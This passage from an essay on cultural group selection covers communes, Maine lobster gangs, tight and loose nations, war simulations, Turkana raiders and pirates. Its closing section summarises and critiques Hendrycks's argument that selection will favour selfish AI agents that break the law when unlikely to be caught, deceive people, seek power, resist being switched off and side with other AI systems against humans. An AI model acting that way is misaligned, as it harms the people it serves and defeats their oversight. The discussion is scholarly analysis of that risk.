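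The Seshat team used more data and new methods in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2022). They again found no sign that belief in moralising gods had made societies more complex, but they no longer concluded that complexity had led to the belief. War and the resources to support it seemed to have encouraged both. The revised conclusion may be correct, but the episode shows how much an answer about early norms can depend on what researchers assume about societies that left no record of their norms.

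The same problem affects research on war. Iron blades and bridle bits survive in the ground for thousands of years, but a village's rule against abandoning comrades leaves no trace unless somebody writes it down. Researchers can therefore date weapons far more accurately than norms, so a statistical comparison of the two as causes of growth is likely to favour weapons.

### Communes with strict rules

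Nineteenth-century American communes kept better records. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 of them, 30 religious and 53 secular, in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). All of them faced a free-rider problem, because members shared what they produced. Sosis and Bressler counted the sacrifices each commune demanded, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco, meat, sex or private property, and compared that number with how long the commune lasted.

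Religious communes with more demanding rules lasted longer, but this pattern did not hold among secular communes. Sosis and Bressler had expected it to hold for both, because they reasoned that sacrifice signals commitment. Someone who only wants free meals will not give up sex and alcohol to get them, so strict rules should keep out free riders in either kind of commune.

Sosis and Bressler explained the difference using the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's work on the sacred. A member of a secular commune who has to give up coffee can ask what good it does, and may leave if the answer is unconvincing. A believer who gives it up for God cannot test the rule this way, and keeping it with others may strengthen the belief behind it. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the communes' records cannot show what members were thinking.

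Communes may also have accumulated more rules because they lasted longer. A commune that lasts eighty years has more time to add rules than one that fails after two, and historians are more likely to record them. That could produce the pattern among religious communes even if the rules did not help them survive. It does not obviously explain why secular communes showed no such pattern, though few of them lasted long enough to accumulate many rules. Sosis reported in *American Scientist* in 2004 that 39% of religious communes were still operating after twenty years, compared with 6% of secular ones.

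A commune can also last a long time without spreading its norms. The Shakers, who required celibacy, have survived for more than two centuries but now have only a handful of members. The Hutterites also demand a great deal of their members, including common ownership of property, but they marry. They had about 400 members when they settled in North America in the 1870s and now number in the tens of thousands. They have large families, and when a colony grows too big, it splits and founds another with the same rules.

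### Lobster gangs in Maine

Groups can also acquire better norms by copying their neighbours. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, looked for this process among Maine lobster fishermen. A fisherman there needs a licence by law and, in practice, acceptance by a harbour gang, a group of between eight and about fifty boats that claims a stretch of water. Gangs warn intruders and then destroy their traps, which is illegal and often provokes retaliation. Each member benefits from the territory, but those who defend it risk injury, prosecution and the loss of their own gear.

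Most mainland gangs strongly defend the water near their harbour but care less about water further out. Gangs on islands, and a few on the mainland, defend their whole territory up to a sharp boundary. Around 1960, fishermen from the upper part of Muscongus Bay began setting traps at its mouth, where two other harbours fished. After years of cut trap lines, they had turned the outer bay into shared water. Waring and Acheson treat this as natural selection on groups, because an aggressive gang gained at the expense of others. But all the gangs survived, and we don't know whether any other gang adopted the invaders' ways.

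Most of the evidence concerns conservation. If every lobster fisherman sets more traps, they all do more work for fewer lobsters per trap, but each gains by setting more than his neighbours. Many fishermen had wanted a limit since the 1950s. Those in the north-east favoured 400 traps each and those in the south 1,600, so bills to set a limit failed in 17 successive legislatures. In the 1970s, four island gangs of fishermen limited traps in their own waters without waiting for a law. These gangs were close-knit, with stable membership, and already defended sharp boundaries. Larger, looser gangs could not set such limits.

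Later events provide the best evidence of copying. In 1984, one of the four, Swan's Island, persuaded the state to make its territory a legal conservation zone, closed to mainland boats, with a limit of 475 traps. Costs fell there and incomes rose. Monhegan, another of the four, won similar protection in 1998, after a conflict in which somebody sank one of its boats. Fishermen from a third island, Isle au Haut, saw how well the two zones had done and asked for one in 2002, but did not get it. A 1995 law had already divided the coast into seven zones with elected councils. Within three years every zone had voted for a limit of between 600 and 800 traps, and all but one later restricted the entry of new fishermen.

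Waring and Acheson also examined two practices that conserve lobsters but spread without group selection. One was the escape vent, a hole in the trap that lets undersized lobsters out. It saves a fisherman the time he would spend throwing them back, and some who discovered this kept it secret. Word got out anyway, and the law requiring vents passed in 1978 with little trouble. The other was cutting a notch in the tail of an egg-bearing female so that nobody else may sell her. A fisherman gives up almost nothing by doing this.

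For the practices that did require a sacrifice, Waring and Acheson conclude, mainly by elimination, that gangs and zones learned from one another. Gangs rarely die out, divide or exchange members, which leaves imitation as the theory's only remaining mechanism. They acknowledge that they have few well-documented cases of imitation and found no direct evidence that gangs copied one another's territorial tactics.

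A process of elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete, and theirs omits the main rival, which is that fishermen facing the same problem may each have worked out a similar answer for themselves, as happened at Alanya. The seven zones could all have adopted trap limits because everyone had wanted limits for forty years and the new law finally let them vote.

Their method also favours the theory. After a practice has spread, they identify the dominant level of selection as the highest level at which the practice was beneficial. In 1933 Maine passed a law regulating the size of lobsters that fishermen could sell, and by that rule they attribute the law to selection on the state. But the legislature had resisted the bill since 1905, and passed it after catches and prices had collapsed and nearly a third of the fishermen had left the industry in four years. Maine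 was responding to a crisis, and no rival state had displaced it.

In the study, close-knit groups with a secure territory were the first to restrain themselves with good rules, and the state later gave looser groups the powers they lacked. This pattern fits cultural group selection, but it fits self-interested rule-making at least as well.

### Firms in competition

Firms should be a good test of the theory because there are many of them and they often fail. In *The Origins of Human Prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele examined whether competition between firms makes people more trusting. They reasoned that firms whose workers cooperate are more likely to survive competition, so where competition is strong, more people will have cooperative colleagues and come to expect cooperation from people in general.

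American survey data showed that people in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. This could simply be because trusting people choose such industries, so researchers looked for changes in competition that workers had not chosen. American states deregulated their banks at different times, which made it easier to start new firms, and trust rose in states where competition increased. German workers who moved into more competitive industries also became more trusting. The researchers also ran a public goods game in which some groups competed with others, and players in the competing groups reported more trust afterwards.

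The agreement between such different kinds of evidence is impressive and counts against the common belief that competition makes people selfish. It is less clear whether this agreement supports group selection. The researchers did not show that less cooperative firms had closed and been replaced by more cooperative ones. In the laboratory no group had time to replace another, so the players must have changed their own behaviour.

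They had good reason to, because competition between groups changes what a selfish player should do. In the four-player game described earlier, a player who contributes one unit gets back only 0.4. If the group also wins a prize for contributing more than its rival, his unit may determine whether he gets a share. He may then contribute out of self-interest, and he will learn from his partners' contributions that people are reliable.

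People also respond to competition when there is nothing to win. In *Pseudocompetition Among Groups Increases Human Cooperation in a Public-Goods Game* (2012), Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West report that players contributed more to the public good when shown how their group ranked against others, although the ranking did not affect anyone's earnings. A manager who posts a ranking of departments may therefore get more cooperation without any department closing or learning a better norm.

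This result could support the theory indirectly, because a very long history of competition between human groups would be expected to make people ready to rally behind their own. But it also makes present-day evidence harder to interpret, because cooperation could rise under competition either through selection among norms or through a psychology that people already have.

### Strict and permissive nations

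Michele Gelfand, a cultural psychologist, calls nations "tight" if they have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, and "loose" if their norms are weaker and they tolerate more. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), she and her colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. They asked, for example, whether the country had many norms people were supposed to follow, and whether others would strongly disapprove of someone who acted inappropriately. Pakistan scored highest for tightness, at 12.3, and Ukraine lowest, at 1.6. The United States scored 5.1.

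Nations that had faced more threats, including dense populations, invasions, disease and natural disasters, tended to be tighter. Gelfand and colleagues argue that such places need strong norms to coordinate people. Cultural group selection could have produced this pattern if permissive societies in dangerous places had collapsed. But people may also become stricter when they feel threatened, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

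The COVID-19 pandemic offered a test in which researchers had measured the norms before the threat arrived. Gelfand and colleagues (2021) compared 57 countries in *The Relationship Between Cultural Tightness–Looseness and COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*. They estimated that by October 2020, loose countries had about five times as many reported cases per million people as tight ones, and nearly nine times as many deaths. The difference remained after they allowed for wealth, inequality, age and several other factors.

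The study's early end date and the undercounting of deaths both weaken this result. India was among the tightest nations in the 2011 survey, and its worst wave came in the spring of 2021, after the study's data ended. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 4.7 million deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten times the official count. Countries that had faced SARS in 2003 were also better prepared, for reasons largely unrelated to general strictness. Strict norms probably helped some countries early on, when the main defence was for everybody to change their habits at once, but a ninefold difference in deaths is hard to believe.

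Strictness also has drawbacks. In the 2011 study, tighter nations were more autocratic, with less open media and fewer political rights. Jesse Harrington and Gelfand (2014) compared the 50 American states and found less drug use and homelessness in the tighter ones, but also more discrimination, more people in prison and less creativity. Harrington, Paweł Boski and Gelfand (2015) found that both very tight and very loose nations had lower happiness, higher suicide rates and shorter lives than those in between.

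If that pattern is real, stricter norms do not always make a group more successful, and the best degree of strictness would depend on the problems the group faces. Strictness can help a society organise quickly against an epidemic, but it may also make the society less likely to invent the vaccine. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019) found that American culture became looser between 1800 and 2000, as the United States became the most powerful country in the world. One country proves little, but this case fits poorly with the view that stricter societies outcompete looser ones.

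### How fast groups can select norms

Selection by extinction takes 500 years or more to spread one trait, which looks too slow to account for much of the cooperation that researchers observe. Smith notes that cooperation among foragers can change within a single generation, and that related societies share food in less similar ways than they would if they had inherited their customs from common ancestors.

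Imitation could spread norms much faster. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* presents a model in which people copy those who do well, including people in other groups. If a village prospers under a better norm, some people in neighbouring villages copy it. Once enough people in a neighbouring village have done so, following the norm becomes advantageous there too, and it can spread to the next village without a war. Imitation also lets people combine good norms that arose in different places, whereas conquest tends to destroy the loser's useful customs along with its harmful ones.

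The model shows that such spread is possible under plausible conditions, but the case from Maine shows how hard it is to document, even in a small industry with a well-recorded history. Unlike extinction, imitation also depends on what people believe made a group successful, and they may be wrong. A poor country that admires a rich one may adopt its constitution, its dress or its family size without knowing which of these, if any, contributed to its wealth.

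Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks selection among cultures has become dangerously weak. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world once had a vast number of small peasant cultures, many of which failed through war, famine or disease. Those cultures have merged into nations whose elites increasingly share one global culture. Fewer cultures means fewer experiments, and peace and wealth let a culture with bad norms last a long time. Meanwhile, people change their norms faster, often through political and moral campaigns. Hanson expects norms to drift in harmful directions because there is so little selection to correct mistakes. His main example is falling birth rates.

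He worries that cultural evolution has slowed down for norms that a whole society shares, such as those about marriage, schooling or status, which are hard for a single firm or family to change. He does not claim that all cultural evolution has slowed down, because firms still compete and a firm can try a new product or management method by itself.

His argument fits the mathematics, in which selection between groups is much less effective when there are few of them. It only partly fits the values surveys described earlier, which show neighbouring countries converging but the rich West diverging from everyone else. Low birth rates may also have causes other than drift, such as housing prices or the wages parents give up. Strong selection in the past could also have left the world with few cultures, since conquest reduces their number.

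Hanson recognises that selection has not stopped altogether. He expects small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to predominate eventually if nothing else changes. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach 170 million, half the present population of the United States, in about 175 years, much sooner than a norm would spread among New Guinea's clans at the median rate of extinction. They are unlikely to grow this fast for that long, because farmland is limited and some of their children leave. But the Amish show that a norm-bound group can outgrow its neighbours without fighting them or being imitated by them.

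## Rules toward members and restraint toward outsiders

The Amish refuse to fight in wars or to strike back at people who attack them, so their rules include restraint toward outsiders as well as duties to one another. They can practise this restraint because they live in a state that protects them. For most of history, groups had to protect themselves, and competition between them often meant war. Loyalty among members plainly helps a group in war, but it is much less clear that sparing its neighbours ever does.

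### A simulation of altruism and war

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that war could have made altruism and parochialism evolve together, although neither would have lasted alone. They simulated foragers who inherit these two traits from their parents. Altruists benefit their whole group at a loss to themselves, and parochials are hostile to other groups.

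| | Altruist | Nonaltruist |
|---|---|---|
| **Parochial** | Contributes, is hostile to outsiders and fights in wars | Is hostile to outsiders, but neither contributes nor fights |
| **Tolerant** | Contributes and gains from peaceful contact, but does not fight | Gains from peaceful contact, but neither contributes nor fights |

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people. Everyone starts as a tolerant nonaltruist, and the other types appear by mutation. The published outline of the program, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, lists what happens in each generation:

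1. Each group meets another. The chance that the meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other.
2. If it is peaceful, tolerant people gain from every tolerant person on the other side, and parochials gain nothing.
3. If it is hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore seldom fight.
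4. In a war, the side with more fighters either wins or draws. Each fighter on both sides has a 14% chance of dying. A winning side also kills some of the losers, and its children take the places of the dead.
5. The members of each group play a public goods game and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the new generation then moves to groups picked at random.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 70% of one group and 50% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. There is a 15% chance that the groups meet peacefully. If they don't, there is a 20% chance of war, which the stronger group wins 60% of the time. If it wins, it kills half of the losers who survived the fighting. If the groups differed by 40 percentage points instead of 20, it would kill all of them.

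In peacetime, parochial altruists fare worse than other members of their own group. An altruist gets back less than a tenth of what he contributes, and a parochial member can miss out on gains from peaceful contact worth more than twice that contribution. War can reverse this, because when a group with many fighters wins, its children replace the people it defeated. Both altruism and parochialism are needed, since tolerant altruists do not fight and parochial nonaltruists provoke conflicts but leave the fighting to others.

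Over 50,000 generations, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch in either direction in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War kills 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of what Choi and Bowles estimate for early humans from archaeology and ethnography, so the result does not require an implausible amount of killing. Larger groups and more migration reduce the differences between groups that the result depends on, so wars and parochial altruists both become rarer.

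When most people call a group moral, they probably have in mind tolerant altruists, who help their own group and leave other groups alone. Tolerant altruists are rare in both states of this simulation, where most people are either peaceful and selfish or generous and warlike.

### What the simulation assumes about peace

Two of the model's assumptions put tolerant altruists at a heavy disadvantage. Tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks them, and the simulation has no type that would defend its group but never start a war. People of that type could perhaps compete with parochial altruists while still gaining from peaceful contact.

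The other assumption is that groups can grow only by conquest. Peaceful contact makes tolerant people better off than the parochials in their own group, but a group that trades well cannot outgrow one that doesn't. Choi and Bowles made this assumption to isolate the effect of war and make it hard for altruism to evolve. The assumption also removes the most obvious way restraint toward outsiders could help a group compete. The simulation therefore shows that war can favour altruism and hostility together, but not that restraint loses under every kind of competition.

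Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that teaching can readily redirect or override human parochialism. But there is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people gave more to members of their own language group than to others. When the victim belonged to their group, they also punished ungenerous outsiders more severely than ungenerous group members.

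### Turkana raiding parties

The Turkana, the largest of the four Kenyan herding peoples in Handley and Mathew's study, have strict rules for warriors and no police or army to enforce them. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examines 88 recent raids. A raiding party had several hundred men, who were not kin and did not deal with one another from day to day. Each man ran a substantial risk of death, and other Turkana shared the benefits, so he had a reason to hang back or go home.

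Some did, and their communities beat or fined them. Handley and Mathew add that a man who shows cowardice may get less help when he needs it. In the later study *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) described imaginary cases to Turkana respondents and found that they wanted to punish people who fail to punish others or who punish irresponsibly. Henrich and Boyd had doubted that anybody punishes people for failing to punish others. Mathew's respondents at least recognised that rule, though the cases were imaginary.

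Critics of the raiding study offer a simpler explanation based on self-interest. Warriors may punish a man who runs away because he put them in danger, and they may go on raids to win status and cattle. If so, the Turkana are a weaker case of altruism. Under either explanation, the rules that make Turkana warriors reliable comrades also make them more dangerous to outsiders.

Mathew and Boyd conclude that Turkana norms of war benefit the whole ethnic group, which they put at half a million people, at the expense of smaller groups within it. For example, the ban on raiding fellow Turkana applies even to a territorial section that would gain from such a raid. The ban does not cover raids on other ethnic groups.

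### Pirates and their articles

Eighteenth-century pirates separated the two kinds of rule even more sharply. *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), by the economist Peter Leeson, examines how pirate crews cooperated even though, as criminals, they could not take their disputes to court. Many crews agreed on written articles before they sailed. Those of Bartholomew Roberts gave every man a vote and limited the captain to twice an ordinary sailor's share of the plunder. A man crippled in the crew's service was to receive 800 dollars. Anyone who deserted in battle faced death or marooning, much as a Turkana deserter faces a beating. Crews also elected a quartermaster to divide the plunder and keep the captain from abusing his power.

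Conditions were often worse on merchant ships of the time, where captains could beat sailors or cut their rations with little fear of punishment. Judged by how members treated one another, many pirate crews were better governed than the merchant crews they robbed. Leeson explains the articles by self-interest, since a crew whose members cheated or fought one another would capture fewer ships. The rules also spread as crews split. According to Leeson, more than 70% of the Anglo-American pirates active between 1716 and 1726 could be traced to one of three captains.

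Even pirates benefited from some restraint toward outsiders. In *Pirational Choice* (2010), Leeson argues that they generally spared crews who surrendered at once and treated those who resisted brutally, because a reputation for doing both let them take ships without a fight. A captain who killed everyone would have given his next victims no reason to surrender. But this kind of restraint made robbery easier without protecting anyone from it.

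The pirates' success did not last. The historian Marcus Rediker estimates that British and colonial authorities hanged at least 400 of them between 1716 and 1726, and few were left by the end of that period. Crews with good internal rules still could not survive after making enemies of every trading nation in the Atlantic. Privateers, who robbed ships under a government's licence, lasted much longer. They attacked only that government's enemies and could sell their plunder openly in its ports. The comparison suggests that a group of robbers needs to show restraint toward somebody powerful but can still attack others.

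### When discipline makes everyone poorer

Punishing free riders can make a whole group richer when members contribute to a public good such as a dam, but it can make both sides poorer when they contribute to a fight. Klaus Abbink, Jordi Brandts, Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen demonstrated this in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010). Two groups of four competed for a prize. Each player could spend money on the contest, and a group's chance of winning equalled its share of total spending. Neither group got its money back.

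If the prize is worth 100 units to each member of the winning group and players care only about their own earnings, each group should spend 25 units in total. In the experiment, groups spent 257% of the predicted amount, and 869% when members could punish one another. On this scale, the higher figure is about 54 units per player in a contest for an expected prize of 50. If both groups had spent a tenth as much, their chances of winning would not have changed.

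A simple calculation suggests that competition would not eliminate such a wasteful practice if groups with and without punishment spend as much when they meet as they did in the experiment.

| Contest | Expected gain per member |
|---|---|
| Neither group punishes | 34 each |
| Only one group punishes | 23 for the group that punishes, 7 for its rival |
| Both groups punish | a loss of 4 each |

A group that starts punishing ends up poorer but ahead of its rival. If groups grow by displacing rivals, that lead matters more than the loss, and punishment spreads until both sides are losing money. If a group's success depends instead on its own wealth, it should avoid the contest or agree with its rival to spend less.

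It is less clear why players spent so much even without punishment. In a follow-up, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) suggest parochial altruism as one possible reason. But players may just have enjoyed winning, and an experiment with a money prize cannot easily separate the two motives.

Conflict between groups can also change who holds power within them. In one simulation of multilevel selection, groups with the most cooperative members do best when groups do not interact directly. The more often groups raid and fight one another, the more selection favours groups that give their richer members more say in dealings with outsiders. Ordinary members cooperate, even with outsiders, which produces wealth that helps their group win wars. But the least cooperative members of each group become the richest and end up directing its dealings with outsiders. A cooperative group with uncooperative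 leaders can then defeat both a cooperative group with cooperative leaders and an uncooperative group.

This is only a possibility, and the two cases above do not fit it well. The Turkana have no central government and are fairly equal among themselves, and pirates voted on where to sail, yet both were aggressive toward outsiders. The simulation still shows why we cannot infer how a group treats outsiders from how decent its ordinary members are.

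### Keeping the peace is also a free-rider problem

One argument for restraint toward outsiders is that groups at peace can exchange goods and ideas. *The evolution of peace* (Glowacki 2024) defines peace as regular, harmonious relations between groups, in which violence is rare, people expect to settle disputes without it, and relations do not depend on the threat of violence. Glowacki thinks such relationships contributed a great deal to the success of our species.

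By that definition, many famously peaceful societies do not qualify. Some have no one nearby to fight. The Copper Inuit of the Canadian Arctic had about 500 miles of barren coast between them and their nearest neighbours, while Inuit groups that lived close to others often fought deadly wars. Other peoples are too weak to fight. The Semai of Malaysia teach their children to fear strangers and are rarely or never violent toward outsiders, but one Semai man said that with weapons they would drive the Malays off their land. Glowacki puts the Hadza, the !Kung and the Amish in the same position, surrounded by stronger neighbours. These cases show that a weak group may survive by avoiding violence, but they are poor evidence that peaceful groups outcompete violent ones, since the neighbours kept the better land.

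Two groups that would both benefit from peace may still fail to keep it, because a few members of either group can start a war. In societies without central government, a raid is usually the work of a few young men, who may not tell the rest of their community. They attack by surprise when the odds favour them, and most of the dead are people they surprise. Glowacki considers the risk to attackers extremely low in most such raids. The raiders may come home with captives, animals or prestige, but the whole community faces the revenge. Glowacki quotes one person who said "War is bad and nobody likes it" and mentioned the loss of pigs and sweet potatoes.

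A man who raids while his neighbours keep the peace is a free rider, and a group can stop him by punishing him, as it does a coward. So outward restraint usually requires internal norms, at least in a group with restless young men and a tempting neighbour. But a group can have internal norms without outward restraint, as the Turkana and the pirates show. Glowacki calls this an ironic logic, because the institutions that let a group hold its members back also let it send them to war in larger numbers.

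A group that cannot control its members cannot make credible promises to its neighbours, even if its elders sincerely want peace. Norms that discipline members make such promises possible, which is a better argument for norm-bound groups than the claim that moral groups win wars. Whether a disciplined group makes these promises still depends on what it stands to gain.

Most of the 30 published commentaries on Glowacki's article were sympathetic, though some doubted his starting point. Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, object that his analysis leaves out the option of doing nothing. If most people would sooner ignore a neighbouring group than attack it, peace requires less enforcement, because a community has only a few aggressive members to control. But those few are enough to carry out a raid, and doing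 nothing does not produce trade or alliances.

*The roots of peace* (2024) points out that other animals gather peacefully where food is not worth defending. On that view, peace may need no rules when there is nothing to gain by excluding outsiders. Many commentators therefore thought peace was older than Glowacki does. Glowacki (2024) replied that peace in his sense was unlikely before about 100,000 years ago. The two sides largely agree that peace depends on conditions and that the same people can be peaceful with one neighbour and violent with another, which matters more here than the date.

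### When restraint pays

A hypothetical herding people could take 30 cattle from a neighbour they trade with. The trade is worth 5 cattle a year to them, and they expect it to continue for another ten years. If the neighbour learns who robbed it, it will stop trading and take revenge, inflicting losses worth 20 cattle. The herders are better off not raiding if the expected loss from a raid exceeds 30 cattle.

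| Whom they could rob | Loss if the victims know who did it | Chance that they know | Expected loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong neighbour they trade with | 70 | certain | 70 | Restraint |
| The same neighbour, by night | 70 | 1 in 3 | 23 | Raiding |
| A weak neighbour with little to trade | 10 | certain | 10 | Raiding |
| Strangers passing through once | 0 | certain | 0 | Raiding |
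| The weak neighbour, if two strong trading partners would break off trade in protest | 110 | certain | 110 | Restraint |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when restraint benefits a group. It helps when outsiders can retaliate, refuse to trade or join a rival alliance, and are likely to learn who wronged them. Restraint has no such benefit when outsiders are weak and have no allies, when the two sides will never meet again, or when nobody can tell who is responsible. The Rendille's friendliness toward the stronger Samburu fits the first row, and the way neighbours treated the Semai's ancestors probably fits the third.

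Trade alone protects against raids less than it appears to. Glowacki notes that some trade and other cooperation between groups probably exists in every human society, including very warlike ones, and that people often keep trading with individuals on the other side during a conflict. If raiders can rob a people and still trade with them afterwards, most of the loss in the first row disappears. The threat to end trade works only if the victims can carry it out together, which requires internal discipline on their side too.

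The last row matters most for the weak. In the example, two allies lose nothing by protecting their weak neighbour, but refusing to trade with a rich robber normally means giving up something. Each ally may prefer to leave the boycott to the other. Alliances therefore have their own free-rider problem, and a weak people's safety depends on whether its allies can solve it.

A more fundamental objection is that nothing so far requires a norm of restraint. A group of calculating opportunists would hold back in the cases in the first and last rows and raid in the others. It would do better overall than a group that always held back, so competition would favour the opportunists.

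The first of two good replies is that people often misjudge whether anybody is watching or whether they will meet again. Raihani and Bshary argue that evolution may have made individuals helpful toward strangers because wrongly assuming that an encounter is anonymous can harm them far more than wrongly assuming that it isn't. The same reasoning applies to groups. With the figures above, raiders gain from robbing the strong neighbour only if the chance of discovery is below 43%, and they may misjudge that chance.

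The other reply is that if outsiders can tell which groups hold back on principle, they will prefer those groups as partners, especially for dealings they cannot supervise. A trading group with a reputation for keeping honest accounts even when no one checks them will get business that a merely prudent group would not. This resembles Akdeniz and van Veelen's account of commitment, which also requires that others can tell who is really committed. Outsiders who see only a group's public conduct will find it hard to distinguish principle from prudence.

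Neither reply covers outsiders who have no power and no friends, if the stronger group knows this. A norm may still protect them if the group holds it for other reasons, such as religion, or applies a useful general rule without looking for exceptions. But competition between groups then doesn't favor protecting these outsiders, because a rival group that stops doing so is at no disadvantage.

### Widening the circle

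Groups have often dealt with outsiders by making them members. In what is now New York State, five Iroquois nations that had feuded with one another formed a league with a common council to settle their disputes. Each nation's restraint toward the other four became a norm within the league. The nations no longer had to fear attack from one another and could combine their warriors against others. In 1649 these warriors destroyed the neighbouring Huron confederacy to the north-west and adopted many of the survivors.

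Competition can favour extending a group's rules to former outsiders. Suppose three peoples have 100 warriors each, and two of them stop fighting each other. They can now send 200 against the third, which must find an ally, join them or risk defeat. War between large groups can therefore produce peace over larger and larger areas, as it did when large states grew. The people a group absorbs need not become its equals. Conquerors have often made the defeated slaves or tenants, who were members only in that they had to obey the rules.

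Membership can also widen without conquest. Handley and Mathew found that the Borana, the Muslims in their sample, approved of cooperation with other ethnic groups more than the Turkana, Samburu or Rendille did. They suggest that Islam's general ethic of giving may be responsible, and that selection may also act on groups as large as religions. Across all four peoples, respondents were most willing to help outsiders when asked about sharing relief food with a hungry woman or getting an injured man to hospital. Sympathy could explain this, but respondents could also have been treating the stranger as a fellow Kenyan, because the Kenyan state provides relief food and hospitals to people as citizens.

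Each widening leaves fewer competing groups, which weakens the process that produced it. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, that process already fails with two groups. If those two merge, F_ST and the between-group covariance are both zero, and any further change in the norm comes from within the remaining group.

The last merger is also the hardest for the theory to explain. Earlier mergers gave the partners an advantage over a third party, but a group that includes everyone has no outsiders to compete with. Its founders would need other reasons to form it, such as trade or fear of destroying each other. Competition would also no longer help keep the group's rules good. Enforcement could still maintain the rules, good or bad, but no better-governed rival could displace the group or give its members somewhere else to go.

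A group that includes everyone could keep some competition by letting its parts try different rules, as a country does with its firms and a federation with its provinces. Its members would have to design that competition themselves, so that the parts can't win by robbing one another and failing rules can disappear without the people who follow them starving.

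## Whether the conditions for group selection hold among AI systems

The Price equation applies to anything, living or not, that varies, passes on its traits and succeeds to different degrees. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these three properties in 1970 as the conditions for natural selection, and several recent writers argue that AI systems meet them. Whether groups of AI systems also meet them depends partly on what counts as a group.

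A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, which its developer sets by training. A company can run thousands of copies of it at once, each with its own task and instructions.

### Variation, inheritance and success

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them for different purposes. They inherit traits because developers build new versions from old ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually base its design, data and training tasks on earlier models that worked well. AI systems also differ in success because people copy and imitate some more than others.

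Inheritance among AI systems need not work as it does among animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and could improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. Darwin wrongly thought that children inherit habits their parents acquired, but this kind of inheritance suits software quite well.

Groups of AI systems can also meet the conditions. Suppose two companies each run a hundred AI agents, and one company's agents share what they learn with each other while the other's don't. If sharing wins customers, the first company can buy more computing power and run more agents with the same habits. It can copy the agents and their instructions exactly, which no Hutterite colony can do when it founds another. It can also keep expanding as long as it can pay for computers.

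### The case that selection favours selfish systems

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes when it is unlikely to be caught. Companies that use it gain an advantage, and their rivals copy them. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and are hard to switch off. He also expects it to work fast, because several generations of AI systems could pass in minutes.

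Short generations speed up selection only if it quickly becomes clear which version is better. A developer can try a thousand versions of an agent on a coding test in an afternoon, but customers may need a year to discover that an accounting agent has been cheating them.

Hendrycks then asks whether the processes that made people cooperative could also make AI systems kind to people. He thinks reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer in return. Kin selection would not help either, because we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. (He says kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness. Hamilton's rule requires it to be smaller, but the slip does not affect his conclusion.)

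As Smith defines it, relatedness concerns only the trait in question, whereas the comparison with cows assumes it means overall similarity. A person and an AI model that have both learned to keep promises can therefore be related in that trait. Promise-keeping would spread among AI systems if people who keep promises chose to run systems that keep them too.

Hendrycks quotes Darwin's passage on the victorious tribe, but concludes that group selection promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", as among chimpanzees. He argues that once people no longer add anything to a group of AI systems, groups that include people will lose to groups that don't. He expects AI systems to treat one another as members of their group, cooperate among themselves and compete with people.

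Hendrycks is right that group selection does not by itself protect outsiders, but people will not necessarily be the outsiders. If two shipping firms compete, each with its own staff and AI systems, selection between the firms favours systems that help their own firm's staff and defeat the other firm's systems. Selection would divide AI systems from people only if groups made up solely of AI systems competed with groups that include people. All-AI groups would struggle to form while people own the computers, sign the contracts and decide which systems to run. Hendrycks also warns that evolution could lock AI systems into perpetual conflict with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will all belong to one group.

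Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. If people and AI became this dependent on each other, selection would favour AI systems that help their human partners, at least where this helped the combination.

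The idea is speculative, as Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge. An earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from the appearance of a new unit of selection. AI has clearly changed how people store and pass on information. But a person who can replace their AI assistant next month does not form a unit with it, because they do not succeed or fail together. Such a unit would not necessarily be good for the people in it. In a body, for example, most cells work for the whole and leave no lasting descendants.

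### Breeding AI systems

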